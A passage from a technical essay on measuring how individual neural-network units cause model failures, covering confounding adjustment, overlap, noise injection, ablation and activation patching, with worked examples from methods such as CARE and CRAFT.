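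We can restrict the estimate to runs where the unit varies. In network R, we could estimate the effect of B using only runs with U = 1. In a language model, we might use only prompts about dates if the unit never switches on elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single unit, but it makes rankings unreliable because the scores can apply to different populations of runs. If one head varies in 60% of runs and another in a different 5%, the second could rank higher just because its runs are easier to disrupt.

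A modified treatment policy changes a treatment by an amount that depends on the value it would have had anyway, rather than setting it to a fixed value. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shortening every lung operation that lasts more than 60 minutes by 15 minutes. Operations of 60 minutes or less stay as they are, so the investigator doesn't need data on what would happen if they were even shorter.

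To estimate the effect for a unit, let Q(t, z) be the failure rate among runs where the unit has value t and the adjustment set has value z. If the policy changes t to d(t), the estimated failure rate under the policy is

(1/n) Σ_i Q(d(t_i), z_i)

This average is the same as UniVal's, except that each run gets its own shifted value instead of one value shared by all runs. Subtracting the actual failure rate from it gives the effect of the policy.

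Suppose a unit has a value of 3 in some run, and its standard deviation among runs with similar values of the adjustment variables is 0.2. Setting it to zero would move it 15 standard deviations, far beyond the data, while lowering it by 0.1 would move it half a standard deviation. But if the network fails whenever the unit exceeds 1, lowering it from 3 to 2.9 would not prevent the failure, whereas setting it to zero would.

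Even small shifts need some overlap, so they don't help if we hold all the parents fixed. Ring and Schomaker describe another kind of policy that avoids the overlap requirement by changing the odds of treatment instead of its value. It might double the odds that a unit is on. But if a unit's parents determine its value, its probability of being on is zero or one, and doubling the odds changes neither, so the estimated effect would be zero for every unit in the network.

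We could group runs by ranges of the parents' values instead of exact values. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) does this with learned features of text, dividing their values into bins and keeping only the bins that contain both treated and untreated cases. The number of bins grows quickly with the number of parents. Ten parents with four ranges each give 4¹⁰ bins, or about a million.

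Wide bins also reintroduce confounding. Suppose we record only whether at least one of U and V is 1 in network P. Among the runs where this is true, B is 1 in a third and 0 in the rest, so there is overlap. But the network fails exactly when B is 1, so the estimated effect of B is 1, when the true effect is 0. U and V still vary within the bin, and they affect both B and, through C, the failure.

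We can also make the unit itself coarser by treating a whole layer's output as one variable or recording only whether a neuron is on. A coarser unit is easier to study but locates the failure less precisely, and it is still a fixed function of its parents.

**A fitted model that extrapolates.** Suppose we fit the equation

failure = a + bU + cV + eB

to the logs of P and Q. The fit is perfect in both cases, with e = 1 and the other coefficients zero. The answer is right for Q and wrong for P. The equation assumes that, apart from B, the inputs affect failure only by separate amounts that add up. C breaks this assumption in P because it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The perfect fit gives no warning.

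More powerful models don't remove the problem. *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (Im, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model on sequences that each list one case's confounders, action and outcome. To apply the backdoor formula, the method samples confounders from the model, inserts the chosen action and averages the predicted outcomes. This helps when there are too many confounders to tabulate. But the method assumes that the causal graph is known and that every combination of confounders, action and outcome has a positive probability. In a neural network, the model would have to make predictions for combinations of parent and unit activations that never occur.

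### Sampled tokens, dropout and deliberate noise

Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different continuations. If the software logs these probabilities, they are known exactly. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) notes that many hosted models can return them, and compares such data to an earlier experiment in which Bing randomised the positions of its top advertisements.

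If we know the probability of each choice, we can correct for the preceding text without finding two runs that share it. If an agent chose "delete" at a step where it had a 20% chance of doing so, we count that run five times. Averaging the weighted failures estimates how often the agent would fail if it always chose "delete" at that step, as long as it always had some chance of choosing it. For long passages, the weights become too large to manage. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about one in 1,000, so we would count that run about 1,000 times.

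This is evidence about the effect of a token, not of a unit. The token makes a unit vary in later passes, even when we hold the earlier text fixed. But the same token can also affect hundreds of other units, and each may influence the failure through its own path. The token has the same role as V in network P.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. If they left it on and recorded which units it removed, we could compare runs with and without a given unit. There would be no confounding, because no parent influences which units are removed. But the estimate would describe a network that is also missing many other units, which might include a backup for the unit under study. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a related procedure called COAR, which removes random sets of components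 and fits a linear regression to the resulting outputs. Each coefficient estimates the effect of removing one component.

We can also add noise to a single unit. Suppose we flip B with probability 0.1 in networks P and Q, record the resulting value, and let the rest of the network use it. In 10,000 runs, each combination of U and V occurs about 2,500 times, and B is flipped in about 250 of those.

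| U | V | Runs with B = 0 after the flip | Runs with B = 1 after the flip | Failure rate in P (B = 0, B = 1) | Failure rate in Q (B = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,250 | 250 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2,250 | 250 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2,250 | 250 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 2,250 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Adjusting for U and V now gives the correct effects, 0 in P and 1 in Q. Adjustment is still necessary. In P, 2,250 of the 3,000 runs with B = 1 fail, compared with 250 of the 7,000 with B = 0, so the unadjusted estimate would be 71 percentage points instead of 0.

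If we also record B's value before the flip, we don't need U and V. B's final value depends only on the earlier value and the random flip, so the earlier value is its only recorded parent. For a head with 628,000 parents, this would reduce the adjustment set to the head's own output before the noise.

The noise makes this an experiment because it is a random intervention on B, and the log records the results. The method can therefore help after a model has become unavailable, but only if its developers planned for that while they still controlled it. Users would also experience more failures. In Q, the flips raise the failure rate from 25% to 30%.

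Smaller noise does less harm but requires more data. Suppose 10% of runs fail, and we add noise to a unit with a standard deviation one tenth of the unit's usual one. If we regress failure on the recorded noise over 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.3 / (0.1 × √10,000) = 0.03 for a change of one standard deviation in the unit. We could reliably detect only effects of about six percentage points or more. With a million runs, which is feasible for a widely used model, we could detect effects of about 0.6 points.

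Small numerical differences between runs are not a good substitute. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites work that traces them to the way servers group requests into batches as demand changes. Nobody assigns these differences at random, they usually go unrecorded, and demand may be related to what users are asking.

Ordinary usage logs can still make an experiment more precise. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies a case where users choose between models for unrecorded reasons that also affect their satisfaction. Experimental data and simulated outputs are enough to identify the quantity of interest, and the logs only reduce the statistical error.

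### Checking overlap

A classifier that predicts a unit's state from the adjustment set, as in the previous section, also gives a probability for each run. If many of these probabilities are close to zero or one, there are few comparable runs in which the unit's state differs. *ProximalFM* (2026) uses a range of 0.05 to 0.95 to check simulated data in which every probability is above zero and below one by design. In the median dataset, 13.6% of the cases still fell outside that range.

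In the noise example, every probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so all runs are inside the range. With a flip probability of 0.01, all of them would be outside. Overlap would still hold in principle, but each combination of inputs would have only about 25 flips. The classifier must also be good, because a weak one makes the unit look less predictable than it is.

For units with continuous values, Ring and Schomaker propose checking each planned change separately. For every run, we take its adjustment variables together with the unit's new value and count the recorded runs nearby. The investigator has to decide which runs count as nearby and how many are enough. The count depends on the change, so a log may have enough nearby runs for lowering a unit slightly but not for setting it to zero. The check can also help the investigator decide which variable to drop from the adjustment set.

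### Allowing for an omitted parent

Dropping a parent to gain overlap may leave a backdoor path open. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong the remaining confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, the omitted parent is either on or off and its effect on failure is the same in all runs. The bias is then

bias = γ × δ

Here γ is the parent's effect on the failure rate through routes other than the unit. The other factor, δ, is the share of runs with the parent on among runs where the unit is on, minus the same share among runs where the unit is off, with the adjustment set held fixed.

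Suppose we estimate, after adjustment, that a unit raises the failure rate by 12 percentage points, but we omitted a parent that is on in 70% of runs with the unit on and 30% of runs with it off, so δ = 0.4. If the parent raises the failure rate by 20 points through paths that bypass the unit, the bias is 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 points, which leaves an effect of 4 points. If it raises the rate by 30 points, the bias is 12 points and the remaining effect is zero.

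In medicine, δ and γ are usually both guesses because nobody recorded the confounder. With a network, we may have logged the parent and left it out of the adjustment only to gain overlap. We can then measure δ and need to guess only γ. For B in network P, with U = 1 and V omitted, δ is 1 because V always equals B. The estimated effect is also 1, so the true effect falls from 1 to 0 as γ rises from 0 to 1. That range includes the true effect in both P and Q.

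Considering omitted parents one at a time can make the bias seem smaller than it is, because the biases add up when the parents' effects are additive. Suppose we omit 100 parents, each with γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. Each contributes a bias of only 0.1 percentage points, but together they contribute 10 percentage points. A unit in a transformer can easily have this many omitted parents.

### Intrinsic causal contribution

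Another approach varies the random disturbances behind the variables instead of fixing the variables themselves. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a relay race. Runner A hands over the baton late, B passes it on late, and C finishes late. B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay that B added to the one inherited from A.

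In their formal version, every input feature has its own noise term, and the features are functions of these terms. For a feature j and a set I of other features, the contribution is

φ(Y | N_I, N_j) − φ(Y | N_I)

where Y is the network's output, N_j is the noise term of feature j, and N_I contains the noise terms of the features in I. The function φ can be the amount of variance in the output that the given noise terms explain. Different choices of I can give different answers, so Saha and colleagues average over possible orders of the features. If they use only orders in which causes come before effects, they can calculate the result from recorded data, provided that there are no unrecorded confounders.

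They apply the method to input features and eliminate the hidden layers by substitution. If we applied it to hidden units, every contribution would be zero, because a hidden unit is fully determined by its parents and has no noise of its own. In Q, for example, B's contribution would be zero even though B alone determines whether the network fails, because all the variation in B comes from U and V.

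If we add the random flips, B does get a contribution in Q. The variance of failure is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, of which the flips account for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. But this measures the noise we added, and it would change with the flip probability. Intrinsic contribution measures where the variation in failures originates. We need a unit's average causal effect to find out what would happen if we changed that unit.

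## Measuring a unit's effect by setting its value

With access to a network, we can set a unit to a chosen value partway through a run and let the network compute the rest. We don't need an adjustment set, because setting the unit cuts every arrow into it. The unit's parents can still affect the failure by other routes, but they no longer affect the unit, so they can't create an association between the unit and the failure.

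To estimate the average failure with unit T set to t, we repeat this on n inputs and average the results:

E(Y | do(T = t)) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i Y_i(t)

Here Y_i(t) is the failure score on input i with T held at t. UniVal takes the same kind of average, but it needs a random forest to predict each outcome. We instead run the network to get each outcome, so the main statistical error comes from the choice of inputs. If failure depends on a single token, we don't have to sample outputs, because one pass gives the probability of every next token.

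The recorded data for networks P and Q were identical, but we can tell them apart by setting B's value. Setting B to 1 makes Q fail on all four inputs, and setting B to 0 makes it fail on none. P fails on one of the four inputs either way. The test takes eight passes through each network.

### What to put in the unit's place

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no built-in null value for a unit. Removing a unit's contribution therefore means replacing its value with another, usually zero, the unit's average, or its value on another input. These choices can produce different rankings of the units.

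Suppose a network estimates delivery times in minutes by adding the outputs of two units. Unit T outputs 99 for small parcels and 101 for large ones. Unit S outputs −10 on weekdays and +10 at weekends. All four combinations are equally common, and the estimate is always right. The table shows the average error after we change one unit.

| New value | Error after changing T | Error after changing S |
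|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100 | 10 |
| The unit's average | 1 | 10 |
| Its value for a parcel of the other size, same day | 2 | 0 |

Zero ablation removes the 100 minutes that T adds for every parcel, so T looks ten times as important as S. Mean ablation keeps those 100 minutes and removes only the variation between parcels, so S looks ten times as important as T. Patching shows which unit carries the difference between two particular inputs. If the other parcel differed in the day instead of the size, T would score 0 and S would score 20.

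*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads and treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats researcher Neel Nanda's warning that removing a head that mainly adds a constant can ruin the output even if the head ignores the input. When the paper replaced the first-layer heads of a small model with their averages, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

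None of the three choices is guaranteed to reveal a fault. If T's constant were ten minutes too high, every estimate would be ten minutes too long, and no intervention in the table would reduce the average error. We would have to try setting T about ten minutes lower.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the replacement constant that least harms the model's performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

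The choice of replacement value can matter much more when we replace many units at once. In *Through the Looking Glass*, replacing the components that supported a prediction gave results within seven percentage points of each other, whether the new value was zero, the average or a value from a random input. When the experiment instead kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with values from other inputs. Zeroing all the others also removes the components that oppose the prediction, which can make the prediction stronger than it is in the intact model.

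### CARE: scoring every hidden neuron

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, used interventions to choose which neurons to repair. Their method, CARE, first checks whether a network violates a required property. If it does, CARE gives each hidden neuron x the score

E(y | do(x = β))

where y measures the unwanted behaviour. CARE samples inputs, holds the neuron at β, and averages y over the resulting runs. It then selects the 10% of neurons with the highest scores and adjusts their weights.

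A particle swarm does the adjusting. Twenty candidate sets of weights, called particles, start at the original weights and move through the space of possible ones. At each step, a particle keeps some of its previous motion and also moves towards the best set it has found so far and the best that any particle has found. The best set is the one with the lowest value of

(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

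so a larger α gives more weight to accuracy.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a 139-neuron network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its rate of favourable predictions differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, above the 1-point limit they set for the example. CARE scored all the neurons in two minutes, using 12,400 samples, and a few stood out clearly. It selected 13 neurons and adjusted their weights with α = 0.8. The gap fell to 0.70 points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

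The choice of β can change the ranking, because the score reflects only one setting of the neuron. In network Q, B alone determines whether the network fails. With β = 1, B scores 1 and C scores 1/4, so B ranks first. With β = 0, B scores 0 and C still scores 1/4, so C ranks first even though C has no effect on failure. Comparing two settings of each neuron, as the average causal effect does, would avoid this problem.

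CARE's repairs were often effective. Across six fairness tests on three networks, it reduced the gap between groups by 61.9% on average and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Three of the six gaps were still above the 1-point limit, though Sun and colleagues describe all the repairs as successful. CARE also repaired three image classifiers with a planted trigger, a small white square that forces a chosen answer. The trigger's success rate fell from over 98% to about 1% or less. Three other networks advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. On 10,000 inputs that had made each network violate a safety rule, CARE reduced the violation rate from 100% to below 1%. It caused no new violations on 10,000 inputs that the network had handled correctly.

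To test the localisation step, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on neurons selected in other ways. In one test they selected neurons by gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a neuron's value changes very slightly, and in another they selected them at random. They also searched all the weights with the same time limit. The averages below come from their individual results.

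| Neurons adjusted | Reduction in unfairness | Accuracy lost in fairness tests | Reduction in trigger success | Reduction in safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | Over 99% |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

CARE's choice of neurons was clearly better than a random choice for triggers and safety. In the fairness tests, random neurons reduced unfairness more but also lowered accuracy much more. These results are good evidence that the score finds useful places to make a repair, but weaker evidence that those neurons caused the failure, because changing one neuron's weights can compensate for a fault in another. Nobody knew where the faults were, so Sun and colleagues couldn't check the ranking directly the way Küçük and colleagues could with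 Defects4J.

Gradient methods measure the effect of a very small intervention, although Sun and colleagues say they rely on statistical correlations. The weakness of these methods is that a small change may have a different effect from a large one.

### CRAFT: removing attention heads

CRAFT, by Zhu and colleagues, follows a similar sequence in much larger models but removes the selected units instead of adjusting their weights. It addresses two failures of medical models that answer questions about images. In an "arbitration failure", a misleading sentence in the prompt makes the model change a correct answer. In a "brake failure", the model gives a diagnosis instead of answering "unknown" when the relevant part of the image is missing.

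For arbitration failures, CRAFT measures the model's preference for the wrong answer by the margin

δ = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer)

It first runs the model on the same image and question without the misleading sentence and saves the activations. Next, it runs the misleading prompt and replaces the output of one layer, l, with the saved version. The layer's score is

S(l) = |δ_misleading − δ_clean| − |δ_patched(l) − δ_clean|

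Suppose the margin is −2 on the clean prompt and 3 on the misleading one, and patching layer 15 lowers the second margin to −1. Layer 15 then scores 3 − (−1) = 4 out of a possible 3 − (−2) = 5.

CRAFT looks for heads only in the layers with high scores. It removes each head there by scaling its output almost to zero at every token position, then measures how far the margin falls on misleading prompts and how much accuracy the model loses on clean ones. It selects heads whose removal lowers the margin substantially with little loss of accuracy.

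The table shows how often models gave the answer suggested by the misleading text. The first three rows use radiology questions from the VQA-RAD dataset, and the last uses PubMedQA, which has no images.

| Model and position of the misleading text | No change | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the question | 44.62% | 40.77% | 14.36% |
| Hulu-Med 4B, before the answer | 98.21% | 98.72% | 70.26% |
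| InternVL3.5 4B, before the question | 21.71% | 24.00% | 7.43% |
| Qwen3-4B, before the question | 53.70% | 46.30% | 3.70% |

The result in the first row came from removing only six of Hulu-Med's 1,152 heads. Removing them reduced accuracy on clean questions from 100% to 96.41%, while removing six random heads reduced it to 94.87%. Accuracy started at 100% because Zhu and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading text. They also say they kept only questions on which the misleading text changed the answer, which would make the starting rate in the table 100%. Perhaps they applied that filter to only one position of the text.

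CRAFT's selection is better read as a list of repair targets than as a ranking by causal effect. When Zhu and colleagues chose six heads by the fall in the margin alone, the share of misled answers dropped further, to 6.7%. But removing those heads turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 0.5% for CRAFT's choice. CRAFT can therefore leave out a head that contributes heavily to the failure because the model also uses it to answer other questions.

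The selected heads also depend on the questions. When the model could answer only half of the questions correctly without misleading text, 10–25% of the heads overlapped with the original selection. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method then picks up general difficulty and uncertainty as well as the effect of the misleading text.

For brake failures, removing six other heads from Hulu-Med 4B raised the rate of "unknown" answers on masked images from 37.88% to 65.15%, compared with 45.45% for random heads. Accuracy on clean images fell by 9.33 percentage points, so the intervention also interfered with questions the model could answer. The heads also transferred poorly between models, because the rate of "unknown" answers fell slightly when Zhu and colleagues removed the Hulu-Med heads corresponding to those selected in InternVL.

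### CRAFT's argument about confounding

Zhu and colleagues argue that intervention is necessary because adjustment can't satisfy the backdoor criterion. Their causal graph includes a confounder that stands for things like ambiguous images and overlapping words, and they argue that nobody can fully measure it.

But these are properties of the input, and Zhu and colleagues define each layer as a deterministic function of its inputs. So if we record the image and the prompt, we have fixed everything that could confound the relationship between a head and the answer, even what we can't describe. The patient's true condition determines the right answer, but it too can affect a head only through what the model receives.

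Adjusting for the complete input would thus satisfy the backdoor criterion, but it would also fix the head's value, leaving nothing to compare. This lack of overlap is why intervention is still necessary. An investigator who blamed unmeasured confounders instead might try to solve the problem with better logging, which wouldn't help.

Their proof has a related gap because it treats the replacement value as a constant that doesn't depend on the confounder. This is true when CRAFT sets a head to zero, but a patched value comes from a run with the same image and question, so it still depends on how ambiguous the image is. Patching is still valid because we compare two runs on the same input that differ only in the patch, so the image's ambiguity is the same in both.

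The proof also calls the result a "controlled direct effect", which is the effect of a cause when the variables between it and the outcome are held fixed. But CRAFT lets all the later layers respond, and Zhu and colleagues found that later heads attended less to the misleading text after the selected heads were removed. CRAFT therefore measures a total effect, which includes any compensation by later units.

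Mueller calls the same kind of measurement an indirect effect. The two names are compatible because they refer to different causes. Patching measures the total effect of the unit, which is also the part of the input change's effect that goes through the unit.

Zhu and colleagues treat removing a head as a special case of patching in its clean value. Both interventions avoid confounding, but they measure different effects. Suppose a head adds 5 to the margin on a misleading prompt and 2 on the clean version, and no other component changes in response. Removing the head lowers the margin by 5, while patching in its clean value lowers it by 3. CRAFT also removes heads at every position but patches only the eight tokens around the answer. Its layer scores and head scores could therefore disagree without either being wrong.

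A high layer score is also hard to interpret. If the layer output that CRAFT replaces is the whole residual stream, as the equations suggest, the patch also replaces everything earlier layers added at those positions. In the last layer, this would restore almost everything the answer depends on. The deepest layers had high scores even though removing single heads there had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to many components forming the answer together, but the design of the patch may be enough to explain it.

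### Values the network never produces

A network computes a result for any value we give a unit, including values that never occur in ordinary runs. Missing overlap therefore doesn't prevent an intervention, but it can make the result hard to interpret. In the altered version of network R, which fails whenever U or B is 1, setting B to 1 causes a failure in every run with U = 0. This effect is real, but it doesn't explain any recorded failure, because B is never 1 in those runs.

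Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can easily produce combinations of values that don't occur naturally. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. If we take the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They prove that the same can happen with almost any shape other than a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

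They also give an example in which an unnatural value produces a convincing but misleading result. Four activations, h₁ to h₄, feed three units:

K = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

L = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

M = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if K, L or M is above zero, and otherwise "B". Natural inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), which switch on K or L. Natural inputs of class B have activations (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which switch on none of them. No natural input switches on M.

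To find out what makes the network answer "A", an investigator takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the first class B input. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But K and L are still off, and the answer comes entirely from M, which plays no part in any natural run.

Mean ablation can also put a network in a state that doesn't represent its ordinary behaviour. For example, the average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which switches on none of the units, so the network would output "B".

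Grant and colleagues found that three common methods produced unnatural activations in real models, but they stress that such activations aren't always harmful. A change may have no effect on later layers, or the network may respond only to a value's sign. Whether the change matters depends on the claim being made. They describe changes that look harmless in one context but alter the answer in another, so they recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from natural ones.

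As a partial remedy, they train a patching method with an added loss term that penalises distance from natural activations with the same meaning. This reduced the distance in a 7-billion-parameter language model without making the patches less effective. They caution that activations closer to the natural ones can still switch on a hidden pathway.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, offers an automatic check. It records a component's natural activations, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and flags a patched activation a if

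√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)) > 2

For a single neuron, a distance above 2 means the value is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Natural activations have larger distances when there are more dimensions. If a head's output has 64 dimensions and a roughly normal distribution, a typical natural activation has a distance of about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. A better test would be to compare the patched activation's distance with those of natural activations.

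Another difficulty is that researchers rarely know which interventions are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where this is known and uses them to score detection methods.

### Patching a direction instead of a whole unit

Patching a learned direction in the activations is riskier than patching a whole head or neuron. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use a tiny network to explain why. From an input x, the network computes the hidden values a = x, b = 0 and c = x, then outputs 2b + c. Only c carries the input to the output, because a varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and b could affect the output but is always zero.

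Suppose the input is 3 and we patch in values from a run where it was 5. Patching c changes the output from 3 to 5, as expected. Patching both a and b gives (5, 0, 3) and leaves the output at 3. But we can also patch only the direction in which a and b increase together. This changes their sum from 3 to 5 and keeps their difference at 3, so a becomes 4 and b becomes 1. The output is now 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as when we patched c.

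The patch switches on b through the variation in a, so an investigator could conclude that this direction carries the input, although the direction normally has no effect on the output. Lin and Liu list the absence of such dormant pathways among the assumptions needed for a causal claim from patching.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP block so that patching it would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP block increased it by 8%.

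They then split the direction into a part that can affect the block's output and a part that can't. Removing the second part should have changed nothing, but it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.) An MLP block in this model has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on the output. A search procedure therefore has many misleading directions it could find.

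Wu and colleagues disputed how to interpret these results. According to *Parasite Features*, they replied that a genuine representation can also lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't misleading merely because part of it has no effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that they also questioned how common the illusion is in practice. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their tiny network depend on which axes we use to describe the hidden layer. If we rotate those axes, the misleading direction can take over the role of c. They argue that in a real model, this rotation would mix activations from different components.

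*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) questions the direction that passed the test. Its effect was 140.7%, compared with 123.6% from patching the entire residual stream, so the part again had a larger effect than the whole. This is a reason to suspect an illusion but doesn't prove one, because other parts of the stream might counteract the direction's effect. The discrepancy is also much smaller than in the MLP block, where the part and the whole had opposite effects. Comparing a direction with the whole unit takes little compute and is worth doing.

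### Cost and gradient approximations

Testing every head separately takes one pass per head for each input. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes early work by Michel and colleagues, who did this for the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Hulu-Med 4B has eight times as many heads. Testing all of them on the 391 questions that CRAFT used to select heads would take 450,432 passes, not counting the separate check on clean questions. CRAFT narrowed the search to a few layers and needed 111,342 passes, or about 285 per question.

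Hulu-Med took about 0.2 seconds to produce an ordinary answer on the researchers' hardware. At that speed, 111,342 passes would take a little over six hours. Estimating effects from existing logs would require no new passes, but we would have to store the activations and fit a separate statistical model for each head. The overlap problem would also remain.

Learned features are more expensive because there can be millions of them, although we only need to ablate those that are active on a given input. Researchers often use gradients to approximate the results. If a unit has the value t and we want to patch in t′, then

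effect ≈ (t′ − t) × ∂Y/∂T

where ∂Y/∂T is the gradient of the failure score at the unit's current value. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every unit at once. Two ordinary passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to approximate the effect of patching each unit separately, however many units there are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using this method, called attribution patching, to find candidates and then confirming them with exact patches.

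The approximation assumes the failure score changes linearly with the unit's value. Suppose the score is ReLU(T − 1), where T is the unit's value, and we patch T from 0 to 3. The real effect is 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the approximate effect is also zero. If we patch T from 3 to 0 instead, the approximation gives −3, while the real effect is −2.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the gradient changes. This can help when the relationship curves smoothly, but not in the ReLU example, where the line is straight on both sides of the corner. Averaging the gradient over several values between 0 and 3 would work better, but would require more passes. When we use gradients to choose candidates, the missed effect is the more serious error, because we would never run the exact patch that could correct it.

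## From a unit's effect to blame for the failure

A program has a fault where a statement differs from what its developer intended. The compiler condition `P3_0` was faulty because it should have been "less than or equal to". But nobody intended a neuron to have any particular value, so we can't tell whether a unit is doing something wrong, even from an exact measurement of its effect.

Suppose every estimate from the delivery network in the previous section is ten minutes too long. We could correct them all by lowering the output of unit T by ten, but lowering the output of unit S instead would work just as well. In a program, a comment or a variable name might show which of the two was wrong, but in the network there may be no answer. Perhaps training set T too high because the recorded delivery times were out of date, in which case the data needs repair.

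A unit can also have a large effect because it passes on an earlier error. If one unit misreads a date and ten later units use it in turn, correcting any of the ten may prevent the failure. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) addresses the same problem in software. A database library crashed intermittently because two threads competed for the same array index. Log analysis found 14 conditions that predicted the crash, but only three were causally related to it. The paper's method, AID, repairs conditions experimentally, such as by delaying a thread, until it finds a chain from the root cause to the crash.

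The chain of causes behind a network's failure always goes back to the input, which may be a reasonable question. To say where the error began, we need to know what values the units between the input and the output should have had. We sometimes know this, for example when a unit tracks a date that appears in the prompt.

The unit with the largest effect is also not necessarily the best one to change. Mueller cites Hase and colleagues, who found that causal localisation doesn't accurately show where to update a model's weights.

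### Effects along a chain

Unit A can affect unit B, and B can affect the failure, without A affecting the failure. Suppose B copies A, and the output is B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B alone changes the output, but changing A leaves the output at zero because B changes by the same amount. Philosophers say that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. In another example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves his life, but he would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen.

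Mueller gives conditions, due to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, under which the outcome depends on A if B depends on A and the outcome depends on B. It is enough that A can produce every value of B and that every path from A to the outcome passes through B. Single neurons will rarely meet these conditions because many paths bypass them. The whole residual stream can act as a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to identify as the fault.

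This matters for the number-list feature in Pythia 70M, whose parents appeared only when Mueller made that feature the outcome. The parents belong to chains of features, one of which runs from particular numbers, through sequences in any order, to increasing sequences. Another runs from commas in general to commas inside lists of numbers. If the model continued a list wrongly because one of these early features misfired, a ranking by effect on the prediction could identify the list feature and omit the one that misfired.

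An investigator can repeat the search with each highly ranked unit as the outcome, but this produces a longer list with more irrelevant entries. Mueller's second graph also contained features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the particular texts in the sample.

### Two copies of the same cause

Mueller's other problem is overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each enough on its own. For example, a new network, D, reuses units from networks P and Q and fails if either B or C is 1. As before, B and C are copies of each other, and both are 1 in the quarter of runs where U and V are both 1.

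Setting B to 1 makes every run fail, while setting B to 0 leaves the failure rate at 25%, because C is still 1 in the same runs as before. The average causal effect of B is therefore 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but ablating B in the failing runs prevents none of the failures.

| Question | Answer for network D |
|---|---|
| How much more often does the network fail with B always 1 than with B always 0? | 75 percentage points |
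| How many failures does ablating B prevent? | None |
| How many failures does ablating both B and C prevent? | All |
| How many failures does ablating B prevent if C is already ablated? | All |
| How many successful runs fail if we set B to 1? | All |

The whole 0.75 comes from the last row. It measures what B would do in the three-quarters of runs that succeeded, where B was 0, so it shows that B *can* cause a failure, but not that repairing B would help. Someone who ranks units by this effect will find B and C at the top, repair one of them and see no improvement, while ranking by ablation would miss both. Network D also produces the same log as P and Q, so we can't answer any of these questions with an adjusted estimate from that log.

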